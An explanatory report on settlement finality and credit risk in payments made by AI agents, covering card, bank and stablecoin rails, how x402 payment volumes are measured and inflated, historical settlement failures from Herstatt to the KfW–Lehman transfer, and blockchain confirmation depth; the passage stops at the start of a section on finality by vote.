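# Settlement finality and credit risk in payments between AI agents

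## What has to happen before one agent has paid another?

Settlement is the transfer of money that discharges an obligation to pay. Finality is the point after which nobody can undo a payment, and credit risk is the risk that a party owed money or service never receives it in full. Banks and clearing houses, the institutions that tally what banks owe one another, have dealt with finality and credit risk for decades. Both now also matter for AI agents, which are AI systems that can start payments without a person approving each one. Agents buy data, computing power and one another's services, mostly for a few cents at a time. They spend the money of their owner, the person or firm they act for.

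### From instruction to settlement

Suppose agent A owes agent B $100 for a finished job and pays by card. A first sends an instruction naming the payee, the amount and the account to draw on. The bank that issued the card then authorises the payment if A is allowed to spend the money and the account or credit line can cover it. Shoppers treat this approval as payment, but no money has moved yet. Next the banks clear the payment: they exchange its details, match them and work out what each bank owes the other. Settlement comes last, when the money passes from the issuing bank to B's bank and on to B. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual wait for card settlement at one to three business days. Even then the payment may not be final, because it can still be reversed after a dispute.

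While B waits, it bears credit risk, because it may never receive the full amount if whoever owes the money fails. Liquidity risk, which is milder, is the risk that a party able to pay eventually lacks the money when payment is due. B then gets its $100 late, and if it was counting on that money to pay a supplier, it pays the supplier late too.

Principal risk is the risk of handing over the full value of one side of an exchange and receiving nothing. It arises because payment and delivery rarely happen at the same instant. If A had paid the full $100 before B started, and B had then disappeared, A would have lost the entire price. B runs the same risk when it delivers first. The classic remedy is delivery versus payment, in which each side of the exchange completes only if the other does. This is fairly easy to build for two assets on one ledger but much harder when one side is a piece of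 research.

People who study agents count more steps as part of a payment than bankers do. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments between agents, starts with discovery, where the agent finds a seller and fixes what it is buying and on what terms. Authorisation and execution follow, and then accounting, which links each payment to its purchase in the records. In ordinary commerce, a person usually handles discovery and accounting without thinking of them as part of the payment.

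### Four agents and three debts

Suppose throughout that agent A hires agent B for $100 to write a market report. B hires C for $95 to collect the data, and C hires D for $90 to supply the computing. If all the work is delivered and paid for, B and C keep $5 each. "A owes B" is shorthand for whatever claim B has on the people behind A. Who is exposed to whom depends on whether work or payment comes first.

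| Contract | Price | Work before payment | Payment before work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hires B | $100 | B may work and go unpaid | A may pay and get no report |
| B hires C | $95 | C may work and go unpaid | B may pay and get no data |
| C hires D | $90 | D may work and go unpaid | C may pay and get no computing |

Reversing the order moves the risk from seller to buyer without changing its size. The three exposures total $285 either way, on a job for which A's owner spends $100.

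The middle agents are in the worst position. If work comes first, D can claim its $90 only from C, which makes just $5 on the job. D has no contract with A and may not know that A exists. If payment comes first and D keeps the $90 without delivering, C has lost nearly everything B paid it and still owes B the data. Mixed terms are even worse for the agent between them. If C demands payment in advance while A pays only on delivery, B has to put up $95 of its own money and wait for A to pay.

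How much money the four agents need also depends on the method of settlement. Under gross settlement each payment settles separately and in full, so $100, $95 and $90 all have to move. If they move in that order, only A needs funds beforehand, because B pays $95 out of the $100 it has just received and C pays $90 out of that $95. If all three payments fall due at once, or D insists on being paid first, B needs $95 and C needs $90 before either has been paid, and the chain ties up $285.

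Net settlement adds up payments over a period and settles only the differences. Each agent's net position is what others owe it minus what it owes them:

- A: 0 − 100 = −$100
- B: 100 − 95 = +$5
- C: 95 − 90 = +$5
- D: 90 − 0 = +$90

The positions sum to zero. A pays in $100, the other three collect their shares, and neither B nor C has to find any cash. This greatly reduces the liquidity needed, but it requires the participants to extend credit until the period closes. Until then, D has only a ledger entry for its work, and B will receive its $5 only if A pays in its $100.

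### The rails

Agents use the payment channels, or rails, that people use, plus one that suits programs better.

On a card rail, the owner gives the agent a delegated credential, a substitute card number that works within limits the owner has set. Mastercard introduced such credentials in 2025 under the name Agent Pay. They suit purchases of ordinary size but are poorly suited to small, frequent ones because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the network processes each interaction as a separate authorisation. Fees are another obstacle. Jin and colleagues cite a standard American online rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, which would cost a seller about 30 cents on a ten-cent sale. On the chain from A to D, the same rate would cut B's margin from $5 to $1.80, since B would receive $96.80 and owe C $95. Settlement between the buyer's and seller's banks also follows a timetable, though Mastercard (2026)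 announced plans in June for more settlement during the day, at weekends and on holidays, with regulated stablecoins as an option.

In a bank transfer, which doesn't use the card network, the agent or software acting for it instructs the owner's bank to debit one account and credit another. If both parties use the same bank, that bank completes the payment by changing the two balances. Otherwise the two banks must settle with each other, commonly through accounts at the central bank. Systems built for payrolls and bills batch payments and may settle only the net amounts banks owe each other, while instant-payment systems handle each transfer within seconds. In every case, the agent needs some form of access to the owner's account, and the seller depends on the banks to complete the transfer.

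The third payment rail moves stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The tokens are recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. A payer signs transfers with a secret key held in software called a wallet. The owner loads the agent's wallet, typically with USDC, a stablecoin issued by the company Circle, and the agent spends from it. The most common protocol for this is x402, which Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, launched in May 2025. It lets a web server request payment and a program pay within the same web exchange. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signed payment, submits it to the blockchain for the seller and covers the network fee. A single ledger entry both clears and settles the payment. Once it is recorded, B has its tokens, and its remaining claim is on Circle.

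A fee of even a fraction of a cent matters when the payment is itself a fraction of a cent, so some stablecoin systems write to the blockchain less often. The parties exchange signed updates and record only the consolidated result on the blockchain, a method Zhang and colleagues call off-chain-coordinated settlement. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, does this through "sessions". According to Dune's *Market Data Feeds*, an agent authorises a spending limit once and then streams tiny payments against it, without a blockchain entry for each call.

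### Mastercard's service for machines

Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines on 10 June, a service that combines all these rails. It is for payments between programs, including payments worth fractions of a cent. More than thirty companies signed up as early supporters, including Coinbase, Stripe and Cloudflare. Mastercard promised "guaranteed multi-rail settlement across cards, accounts and stablecoins".

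Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines* gives the example of a coffee shop whose agent builds its website. The agent finds suppliers of photographs, text, a domain name and hosting, and proposes a budget. The shop approves a spending limit and chooses a card, a stablecoin wallet or a credit facility as the source of funds. A smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) records the authorisation. The agent then pays each supplier with a voucher, a signed promise that the supplier can verify immediately and redeem later. Suppliers submit their vouchers together for settlement and receive the proceeds in ordinary currency or stablecoins.

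This is deferred settlement, in which the supplier delivers first and is paid later. A supplier holding a voucher has been promised money but has not received any, much like a shop after a card authorisation. Mastercard's guarantee is meant to cover that interval, so the supplier is exposed to Mastercard instead of an unknown agent. Somebody still carries the risk that the agent will not pay. If the spending limit rests on a credit facility, the owner need not have set any money aside, even if the limit is recorded on a blockchain. The launch announcement gives no terms for the guarantee, such as when it starts to cover a voucher or what would void it.

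### How much money moves

Agents make two kinds of purchases, and the figures make sense only if the two are kept separate. In the first, an agent shops for a person, booking a flight or ordering shoes. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* says existing card rails suit these purchases because the amounts are typical of consumer spending. In the second, which Visa calls micro commerce, one program pays another for a data query or some computing, usually well under a dollar. The leading protocols divide in roughly the same way. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, describes Google's AP2 as a way to verify that a user authorised an agent's purchases, and the ACP of OpenAI and Stripe as a way to buy from a merchant inside a conversation. The Machine Payments Protocol and x402 are for programs buying from servers, the category that includes A's contract with B.

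Outsiders can count x402 payments because blockchains are public, but the totals exclude agents' card and bank payments. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported the newest figure, from the analytics firm Chainalysis. By the third quarter of 2026, programs had made more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, up from roughly 1,500 by mid-2025. Over 87% were for less than ten cents. The median time between a new wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes.

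The sums are small. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each. Jin and colleagues found 11.6 million payments in a thirty-day window ending around 3 August 2026, worth $639,049 in total, or about 5.5 cents each. At that pace, a year's payments would total less than $8 million.

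Other sources give different totals. Hodge, writing for the analytics firm TRM Labs, found $52.7 million across three blockchains. OpenZeppelin (2026) cites a report by the investment firm Keyrock that put the total at $73 million by April 2026, while Visa's adjusted figure is roughly $15.0 million since launch. Some of the difference comes from the dates and blockchains covered, and much of the rest comes from what each source chose to count.

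### Why the counts mislead

Nothing on the blockchain marks a transfer as x402. The web request that made it an x402 payment happened off the blockchain, and Base keeps only a general-purpose record of a signed transfer, identical to the record that unrelated programs leave. Researchers therefore look for that record and keep only the transfers that a known facilitator submitted. The measured payment total depends heavily on the rule used. Ling and colleagues found that all transfers with such a record totaled $772 million, compared with $44.1 million after they applied their list of facilitators. Counting every USDC transfer from any address that ever submitted such a record would have given a total of $42.3 billion.

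Even a correctly identified payment may be someone paying themselves. Payers can generate traffic almost for free because facilitators cover the network fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that facilitators paid about $355,583 in fees for all the payments counted. They traced how wallets were funded and sorted the payments by where the money ended up. About 21% were fictitious, meaning the payer and payee were the same wallet or the money circulated in a provably closed loop. Three wallets that paid almost only themselves produced most of these in November 2025, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. Another 64% stayed inside clusters of linked wallets. In one cluster, a funder put $10,000 into 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, and the hub sent 98% of what it received back to the funder.

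The 64% is harder to interpret than the 21%. A company that runs wallets for real customers could produce the same pattern in its own bookkeeping, and Ling and colleagues do not call these payments fake. They therefore estimate the independent economy at no less than $187,861, the amount that demonstrably reached a service listed in the main x402 catalogue, and no more than $20.3 million.

Forwarding also inflates volume. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), whose payment data run to September 2026, examined one x402 contract on Base through which $130,171 had passed. Most of it moved on a single day, 4 December 2025. Someone sent in $9,997, the recipients split it and passed it on, and the next recipients did the same, so at least 42% of the day's volume was the same dollars counted again. This can happen without any deception. If A, B, C and D all settle gross on a blockchain,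 an observer adding up transfers will record $285 for a job that cost A's owner $100.

A payment also does not show that an agent made it. According to Chainalysis, as reported in crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*, much early x402 traffic came from buyers of a novelty token called PING, who had to pay through the protocol to create their tokens. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to match payments to agents in a public registry and could do so cleanly only when a payment went directly into a wallet that exactly one agent had declared as its own. Several agents often share a wallet. Others receive money through a common escrow, a pool that a program holds until stated conditions are met, where the deposit does not identify the eventual recipient. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a little-known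 dashboard, names 584 of 39,843 paying addresses, under 1.5%, and reports an all-time total of about $1.0 million settled between agents.

Chains like the one from A to D seem to be rare so far. When Ling and colleagues mapped who pays whom, they found separate stars, each with many payers around one hub. Very little money flowed back, and hardly any passed through intermediaries. Mastercard's launch examples have a similar shape, with one buyer paying several sellers. The flower shop's agent buys a domain, hosting and images from different providers, and the logistics agent pays for freight, a loading bay and storage. None of these sellers has to hire anyone else before it can deliver.

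## How have payment systems failed, and what was changed afterwards?

Banks pay one another in long chains, which agents have mostly not formed yet. One bank pays a second with money it expects from a third, often in another currency and another time zone. Shen (1997), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports in *Settlement Risk in Large-Value Payments Systems* that by 1996 the foreign currency traded on an average day was worth more than the combined capital of the hundred largest American banks. Most of today's settlement rules exist because such a chain failed or because someone showed that one could.

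### Herstatt, 1974

Bankhaus Herstatt was a medium-sized German bank that traded heavily in foreign currency. On 26 June 1974, several banks owed it Deutsche marks and expected dollars in exchange. The marks moved through the German payment system, which by Shen's account stopped taking payments at 1:30 p.m. The dollars were to move through New York later in the day. At 3:30 p.m. German time (10:30 a.m. in New York), the authorities closed Herstatt. Herstatt's New York bank then stopped all payments from its dollar account. Herstatt's trading partners had paid their marks irrevocably and received no dollars in return. Galati (2002), in *Settlement risk in foreign exchange markets and CLS Bank*, puts the transactions awaiting settlement at about $200 million.

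This was a clear example of principal risk. The banks had only an unsecured claim in Herstatt's insolvency, which might pay much less than they were owed, and only after a long delay.

The panic that followed did more damage than the loss itself. Other banks in New York refused to pay until they had confirmation that the money due to them had arrived. Each bank had good reason to wait, but each confirmation depended on another bank's payment. Over the next three days, the value of payments through New York's net settlement system fell by an estimated 60%. According to *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the turmoil subsided only after major central banks signalled that they would supply liquidity.

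Banks could be exposed for days, well beyond the few hours between time zones. Galati cites a central bank survey from 1995, two decades after Herstatt, which found that at least one or two business days commonly passed between the moment a bank could no longer cancel its own payment and the moment its receipt of the other currency was final. A bank could need another day or two to confirm that it had been paid, so it might be exposed for more than three days without knowing whether anything was wrong.

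### Making both sides move together

For securities, the solution to this problem is delivery versus payment. Operators link the system that records who owns a bond to the system that holds the buyer's money, so that both transfers happen at the same moment. Shen adds that the payment must be final immediately, because the seller remains exposed if the bond is transferred in exchange for a payment message that someone can still revoke. Linking the systems also costs money, and a shortage of cash in one can then delay deliveries in the other.

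Payment versus payment applies the same idea to two currencies, but it took 28 years to arrive. In the meantime, banks netted their trades, which cut the amounts they had to settle by roughly half between pairs of banks and by about 70% within a group. Central banks extended the hours of their payment systems so that they overlapped more. These measures made the exposure smaller or shorter, but one side still paid first. A group of large banks set up CLS Bank in 1997 to provide payment versus payment, and it opened in September 2002 with seven currencies.

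Galati describes how CLS then worked. Members submitted their trades by midnight, Central European Time. At 6:30 a.m. CLS told each member the net amount it owed in each currency, and members paid these amounts between 7:00 a.m. and noon, with hourly deadlines. CLS settled each trade separately on its own books for the gross amount, crediting one currency and debiting the other in the same step.

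CLS also had to avoid becoming the creditor of a failed member, so it required each member's total balance across all currencies to stay at or above zero. To allow for exchange-rate moves, it calculated this balance by marking down the currencies a member held and marking up those it owed. If a member failed to pay in its euros, CLS would still hold that member's dollars and could swap them with banks that had agreed in advance to supply the euros.

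Payment versus payment protects the principal but little else. If a trade doesn't settle, a bank keeps its own currency but lacks the one it was counting on, and must find it elsewhere at short notice. Members must also meet demanding hourly deadlines. They may use a further swap to reduce their pay-ins, but one half of that swap settles outside CLS, where they again risk losing the principal.

Some firms stay out altogether. *FX settlement risk* (2022), an earlier BIS article, reports that smaller firms find membership or indirect access too expensive. It also mentions that Barclays lost $130 million to a small currency exchange in March 2020.

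According to *Uncovering FX settlement risk*, 36% of currency settlement by value used payment versus payment in April 2025, while 10%, or $1.4 trillion a day, had no protection. About a quarter of the unprotected amount could have gone through a payment-versus-payment system, and some of that quarter probably missed the cut-off time. Trades agreed and settled on the same day can't use these systems because instructions must arrive the night before. Excluding transfers within banking groups, the unprotected share has fallen from 32% in 2006 to 15%, mostly because of netting. The share using payment versus payment rose only from 54% to 56%.

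### Spending money before it settles

Netting has its own weakness, which worried American regulators in the 1980s because of CHIPS, the privately owned New York system that handled most international dollar payments. During the day, CHIPS passed on payment messages and kept a running tally. It closed at 4:30 p.m., sent each bank the net amount it owed or would receive, and normally finished settling by 6:00.

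A bank that received a CHIPS payment message at ten in the morning held a promise that came due that evening. Folkerts-Landau, Garber and Schoenmaker (1997) describe accepting such a message as a form of credit, given on the assumption that the sender will cover what it owes at settlement. Banks could have made customers wait until then to spend the incoming money, but Clair (1989), in *The Clearing House Interbank Payments System*, explains that competition had made immediate access common practice. By September 1988, the credit that banks extended to one another over CHIPS during the day averaged $45 billion. None of it appeared on their balance sheets, which record positions at the end of the day.

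If a bank could not settle, CHIPS's rules called for an unwind, in which the system would delete every payment to and from that bank and recalculate what the others owed. An unwind changes the position of every bank that had dealt with the failed one, and it would not recover money that customers had already sent on through another system.

Shen works through a case with three banks, each holding $2 million in cash. Ash pays Birch $15 million and Cedar $10 million, Birch pays Ash $10 million, and Cedar pays Ash $20 million. After netting, Ash and Birch should each receive $5 million and Cedar should pay $10 million. Cedar is $8 million short, so the system removes all payments to and from Cedar. Ash loses $20 million of receipts but only $10 million of payments, so it now owes $5 million instead of receiving $5 million. Ash can't cover that either, so Birch goes unpaid even though it never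 dealt with Cedar. Cedar's $8 million shortfall has led to the cancellation of all $55 million of the day's payments.

The chain of four agents would fare worse under net settlement. If A fails to pay in its $100 and an unwind removes its payment to B, B owes $95 instead of collecting $5. If B can't pay and its payment to C is also removed, C owes $90. If C can't pay either, D gets nothing for its computing.

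### Humphrey's simulation

CHIPS had never had an unwind, so in 1986 the economist David Humphrey simulated one with data from the system. *Estimating Settlement Risk and the Potential for Contagion* (Northcott, 2002) describes his method. Humphrey assumed that one participant failed to settle on a given day, deleted all its payments and recalculated everyone else's net position. He counted another bank as failing if its position had worsened by at least the amount of its capital and it now owed money on balance. He then deleted that bank's payments too, and repeated the process until no remaining bank met both conditions.

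After one large participant was removed, 37.3% of the institutions defaulted. Clair, citing the same work, adds that the unwind would have affected 30 to 40% of the payment messages sent over CHIPS.

The evidence for this number is thin. Humphrey ran three simulations on two days of data. Capital is also an odd test of whether a bank can pay by six o'clock, since a well-capitalised bank may be short of cash and a poorly capitalised one may be able to borrow. The simulations assumed that banks could not recover money from customers who had already spent it, and ignored anything the failed bank's estate might eventually pay.

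Later researchers found much less contagion. According to Northcott's summary of their study, Angelini, Maresca and Russo removed each participant in the Italian netting system in turn, on each of 21 business days. When a major participant failed, only 0.3% of the others also failed. On an average day, 4% of the participants could cause another bank to fail. A Finnish study found a similar amount of contagion, though one failure could still cause the survivors serious trouble. Northcott modelled a Canadian system and found little or no potential for contagion.

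Two further studies of lending between banks more broadly found that the spread of failures depended on how much creditors recovered. In Furfine's American data, the failure of the most significant bank caused up to 3% of the others to fail if creditors recovered nothing, and none if they recovered 95%. Upper and Worms found large-scale contagion in Germany only when recovery fell below 60%.

However, recovering money from a failed bank can take years, and settlement is due the same evening. A high recovery rate reduces credit risk, because fewer banks are ultimately ruined by their losses, but it doesn't give Ash the cash it is missing that evening. Furfine assumes that the central bank provides the money immediately, so the result is reassuring partly because it assumes a rescue. Humphrey's 37.3% is too rough to serve as a forecast, but the later studies don't rule out the liquidity problem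 behind it.

### Limits, collateral and gross settlement

CHIPS responded with limits, and its computers held back any payment that would breach one. Each bank set a ceiling on the net amount it would accept from each of the others. CHIPS also capped what a bank could owe the whole system at 5% of the sum of the ceilings the others had set for it. In Shen's example, fifty banks allow a bank called Dates $20 million each and another fifty allow it $10 million each. The ceilings add up to $1.5 billion, so Dates may owe the system no more than $75 million at any moment.

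A cap limits the shortfall when a member fails, but someone still has to cover it. CHIPS members agreed to share the loss and posted collateral for their shares. A member might set its ceilings too high if others would bear most of the loss, so its share rose with the ceiling it had set for the failed bank. If Dates failed owing the full $75 million, a bank that had allowed it $20 million would pay $1 million, and one that had allowed it $10 million would pay $500,000. By 1997 CHIPS was confident that it could settle even if the two members with the largest debts failed together. In exchange for this protection, limits sometimes delayed payments, members tied up collateral, and sound banks agreed to cover a failed bank's shortfall.

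Many central banks preferred real-time gross settlement, which settles each payment across accounts at the central bank as soon as the instruction arrives, provided the payer has the money. This leaves no evening settlement to fail and no payments to unwind, but banks need more liquidity. In the example of the three banks, netting needs $10 million, all from Cedar, while gross settlement could require $25 million from Ash, $10 million from Birch and $20 million from Cedar.

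Switzerland ran such a system without lending to its members during the day, and on an average day at least 45% of payments had to wait for funds. In 1993, banks had submitted 95% of their payments by 2 p.m., but only about half had gone through by then. A central bank can shorten the queue by lending, but it then carries the risk itself. The Federal Reserve let banks overdraw without collateral up to a cap, and began charging them for it in 1994. Several European central banks lent only against good securities.

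CHIPS now offsets payments against one another continuously and makes them final during the day, so it no longer builds up a full day of unsettled obligations. The Clearing House (2026), which runs CHIPS, reports that the system handled just over $2 trillion each business day in 2025 and completed 87% of payments with finality in under a minute.

### The Bank of New York, 1985

On 21 November 1985, delivery versus payment helped turn a software fault into the largest emergency loan the Federal Reserve had made until then. The Bank of New York was one of four institutions that cleared most trades in US government securities for the big Wall Street brokers. It received securities from sellers and passed them on to buyers over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's transfer system. Each time securities arrived, Fedwire took the price from the bank's account and paid the seller. The bank got its money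 back moments later, when it delivered the securities to the buyer.

*Discount Window Lending* (Ennis and Price, 2015) traces the failure to newly installed software. It broke down once it had processed 32,000 transactions, a volume the bank had reached the day before, and damaged the database that recorded where the securities should go. Securities kept arriving and Fedwire kept paying for them from the bank's account, but the bank could deliver almost none. Its overdraft exceeded $20 billion by 2:15 p.m. and was nearly $30 billion by 8:30 p.m. The New York Fed kept its systems open into the night while the bank delivered what it could and borrowed in the market. At 2:15 a.m. the New York Fed lent the bank $22.6 billion, one and a half times the bank's total assets.

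The sellers lost nothing because delivery versus payment had worked for them. The Federal Reserve had taken on the exposure, with the securities and the bank's own assets as collateral. The bank was solvent throughout and lacked only liquidity.

The clearing bank paid 7.5% on the main loan, less than the market rate for overnight loans between banks. If a clearing bank can expect rescue on such terms, neither it nor its customers have much reason to pay for backup systems. Paul Volcker, then chair of the Federal Reserve, supported a penalty rate for loans that followed operating failures. The Federal Reserve Board's *Policy to deal with exceptionally large borrowings from discount window*, which concerned loans of this kind, followed in May 1986. Since 2003 the Fed has charged a penalty rate on emergency lending in general.

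Ennis and Price also question whether the rescue was efficient. They argue that everyone in a clearing system has a contract with someone, and can demand a lower price from an unreliable clearing bank or choose another. On that view, an outage is like a carmaker not receiving its parts. Events the next morning count against this argument. While the bank was still in difficulty, the New York Fed stopped accepting securities for it for about an hour and a half, and the New York Fed's president later testified that other firms became less willing and able to trade securities among themselves.

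When an outage prevents a bank from sending payments, other banks can limit the damage if they quickly stop paying it. *Payment System Design and Participant Operational Disruptions* (2012), from Australia's central bank, simulated a participant that could receive money but not send it. If the other participants kept paying it as usual, their cash built up in its account. In designs that did not offset payments between pairs of banks, over 40% of the payments the others owed one another then went unsettled. That share fell to between 8% and 12% if they stopped paying the affected participant within ten minutes.

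### When the law reaches backwards

A payment can be final under a system's rules and still be open to challenge in court. Several European countries had "zero-hour" rules, which backdated a bankruptcy to the start of the day of the court's order. Suppose a bank paid another €50 million at ten in the morning and a court declared it insolvent at three in the afternoon. Under the rule, the paying bank had lost the power to dispose of its money at midnight, so the liquidator could demand the €50 million back, even if the recipient had already spent it.

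Real-time gross settlement did not protect against the rule, because the rule applied even to payments that had already settled. The effect could be worse in a netting system. Cancelling one bank's payments for the day would change all the other banks' net positions, so the law itself would cause the same unwind that Humphrey had simulated.

The EU responded with the Settlement Finality Directive of 1998. Under the directive, an insolvency begins when the court or authority makes its decision, and it does not retroactively change a bank's rights and obligations in a protected payment system. Payment orders that entered the system before the decision remain binding, as does any netting of them. An order that enters afterwards can be binding only if the system carries it out the same day and its operator neither knew nor should have known of the insolvency. Each system must also define the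 point after which nobody can revoke an order.

The failed bank's other creditors bear most of the cost, because they can no longer use the zero-hour rule to recover money that left through the system that morning. The protection covers only systems that a member state has formally designated. People can still sue over the underlying deal, for instance over fraud, provided that the claim doesn't undo the transfer inside the system. The recipient of a final payment may therefore still have to pay an equal sum back.

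### KfW and Lehman Brothers, 2008

On 15 September 2008, the German state development bank KfW automatically sent Lehman Brothers more than €300 million for one side of a currency swap. According to DW's *Germany's "Dumbest Bank" to Press Charges Against Own Staff*, the payment left hours before Lehman declared itself insolvent, and KfW never received the $500 million due in return. The BIS gives KfW's loss as €300 million, while Reuters' *Officials search KfW state bank in funds transfer probe* puts the transfer at €319 million.

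KfW lost its money the same way Herstatt's counterparties had 34 years earlier, by paying one currency before receiving the other. Payment versus payment would have held back the euros until the other currency was paid. CLS had offered this for both currencies since 2002, but this swap evidently settled outside it. Unlike in the Herstatt case, a program released the money on schedule, following an instruction that had been sensible when it was entered, even though Lehman's difficulties were by then common knowledge. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that KfW had failed to update the counterparty check that would have blocked the transfer.

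The Local's *KfW transfer to Lehman reportedly no mistake* (2008) gives another account, citing a report in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung that KfW's bankers had seen the danger over the weekend and chose to go ahead with the swap. If so, the fault lay in human judgement, and a more recent check on Lehman might not have prevented the payment. German prosecutors investigated why KfW had not blocked the transfer despite the warning signs. In both accounts, KfW had no working safeguard between the decision to trade and the release of the cash.

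The obvious remedy is to check the counterparty again at the moment of payment and let someone halt the transfer, but halting carries its own risk. After Herstatt failed, payments in New York stalled because banks held them back until they felt sure of one another. Programs that all stop paying on the same rumour could cause a similar stall faster.

### The 2012 principles

The Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures, published in April 2012, drew many of these lessons together. The Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems, a central bank committee, wrote them with IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators. The committee had monitored the campaign against Herstatt's problem in the 1990s. The 24 principles apply to important payment systems, clearing houses and similar institutions.

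The Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures require a sound legal basis and final settlement by the end of the day, and preferably sooner. A system that settles two linked obligations must eliminate principal risk. Operators must hold enough resources to cover their exposure to participants, have rules ready for a default, and plan to restart critical computer systems within two hours of a disruption.

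Meeting these standards is expensive, and small firms often reach a payment system through a bank that belongs to it. They then depend on that bank to tell them promptly whether a payment has settled. In 1997, by Shen's account, customers commonly heard a day late, and many simply assumed that the money had arrived. None of the remedies came free:

| Failure | Where it appeared | Main remedy | Cost of the remedy |
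|---|---|---|---|
| One side pays first | Herstatt, 1974 | Delivery versus payment; payment versus payment through CLS | Fees and strict deadlines; some trades and firms remain outside |
| Parties act on unsettled messages | CHIPS in the 1980s | Real-time gross settlement, or netting that becomes final during the day | More cash needed early, or central bank lending |
| Netting unwinds | Humphrey's simulation, 1986; never on CHIPS itself | Debit caps, collateral and loss sharing | Idle collateral and delayed payments; sound banks pay for a failed one |
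| An outage becomes a funding gap | Bank of New York, 1985 | Emergency loans at a penalty rate; backup systems; a quick halt to payments | Weaker incentives to prevent outages; a halt can unsettle others |
| Law reverses a settled payment | Zero-hour insolvency rules | Settlement Finality Directive, 1998 | Other creditors cannot reclaim the money under those rules |
| Automation pays a failed counterparty | KfW, 2008 | A fresh check before release; payment versus payment | Slower payments, and possible gridlock if many payers stop at once |

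## When does an agent's payment become final?

When agent A sends B 100 USDC for the market report, people may call the payment final at any of three moments. The earliest is acceptance, when software checks A's signature and finds enough money in the wallet. No tokens have moved yet, and A could still spend them elsewhere. Technical finality comes when the ledger entry is so unlikely to change that B can ignore the risk. Legal finality comes when the law treats A's debt as discharged and no longer lets anyone, including A's creditors in a bankruptcy, undo the transfer. Under the zero-hour rules, a court could undo a bank payment that had already settled, and a blockchain transfer can face the same kind of challenge, however hard the ledger is to alter.

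The law can treat a debt as discharged before any money moves. In *Re Charge Card Services* (1988), a fuel-card company had failed while it owed money to garages. The English Court of Appeal held that motorists had discharged their debts to the garages by paying with the card, so the garages could claim only against the failed company.

The usual times differ widely between payment rails. The table shows American timings for the bank transfers. ACH, the Automated Clearing House, is the American network for batched payments.

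| Payment | Signature or instruction accepted | Record very unlikely to change | Debt discharged in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Within seconds | One to three business days to settle, but a dispute can reverse the payment for about four months | Often at approval, depending on the contract and subject to dispute rights |
| ACH transfer | When the bank takes the instruction, often hours before settlement | Up to two business days to settle, but a bank can return an unauthorised consumer debit for about 60 days | For a credit, when the payee's bank accepts it; for a debit, usually on condition that the payment does not come back |
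| Instant bank transfer | Within seconds | Within seconds | Within seconds, when the payee's bank accepts it |
| USDC on Base | In under a second | 0.2 seconds to enter a block, about 20 minutes for full technical finality | No general rule; the contract decides |

An ACH credit is a payment that A's bank pushes to B, while an ACH debit is one that B's bank pulls from A's account. Pulled payments are returned more often, because A may lack the money or deny agreeing to the payment. Instant transfers are always pushed. On FedNow and RTP, the two American instant systems, the sender cannot revoke a payment once the payee's bank has accepted it, so the three moments almost coincide, whereas on a blockchain they can be far apart in time.

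### Counting confirmations

A blockchain groups transfers into blocks, each of which builds on the one before. If several computers can propose blocks, two versions of the most recent blocks may coexist until the network drops one, in what is called a reorganisation. Transfers in the dropped blocks disappear unless they are also in the surviving version. A block is less likely to be dropped when many others have been built on top of it, because a rival version would have to replace them all.

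Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, use a standard way to put a ceiling on this risk:

P(a block k deep is reversed) ≤ e^(−αk)

Here k is the number of confirmations, meaning the depth of the block, and α is a constant that differs from chain to chain. Each extra block multiplies the ceiling by e^(−α). If α is 0.5, that factor is about 0.61:

| Depth in blocks | Highest chance of reversal when α = 0.5 |
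|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 6 | 5% |
| 12 | 0.25% |
| 30 | 0.00003% |

Suppose B wants the risk to be below 2^(−20), or about one in a million. Then e^(−0.5k) must be smaller than 2^(−20), so k must exceed 20 × ln 2 ÷ 0.5, which is 27.7, and 28 blocks are enough. The formula from Li and colleagues halves the permitted risk to leave a margin, so it uses 21 in place of 20. That gives 29.1, which rounds up to 30 blocks. At two seconds a block, B waits one minute.

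The α value of 0.5 is only an illustration. According to Base's *200ms blocks*, the chain switched from one block every two seconds to five blocks a second on 5 November 2026. Thirty blocks now take six seconds, but they may not give the same protection. If reorganisations come from network faults that last a certain number of seconds, ten times as many blocks now pass during each fault, and α per block falls to about 0.05. B would then need 292 blocks, or 58 seconds. A seller whose software still waits for 12 blocks now waits 2.4 seconds instead of 24.

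For Base, Li and colleagues recommend waiting at least three blocks for purchases under $1, to keep the risk below 1%, and at least 12 for those above $10, to keep it below 0.01%. These numbers don't fit a single value of α, because if three blocks were enough for the 1% target, six would be enough for 0.01%. Accepting more risk on smaller payments is still sensible, since a 1% risk on a ten-cent payment costs the seller a tenth of a cent on average. Longer waits also quickly become inconvenient. In Li and colleagues' tests with two-second blocks, the median time to finality rose from 6 seconds with a three-block wait to 25.1 seconds with a 12-block wait.

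The formula also assumes that the seller knows how many blocks deep the payment is. An x402 seller often relies on a facilitator for this. Li and colleagues show that if the facilitator wrongly reports finality with probability μ, and the chance of a reorganisation is p, the chance of an unpaid sale is at least μ × p. Asking the facilitator to wait for more blocks doesn't help if its reports are wrong, though a seller can check the chain itself. In the three x402 software kits they audited, some settings released the service before settlement, and those that waited for the ledger waited for one confirmation.

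### Finality by vote

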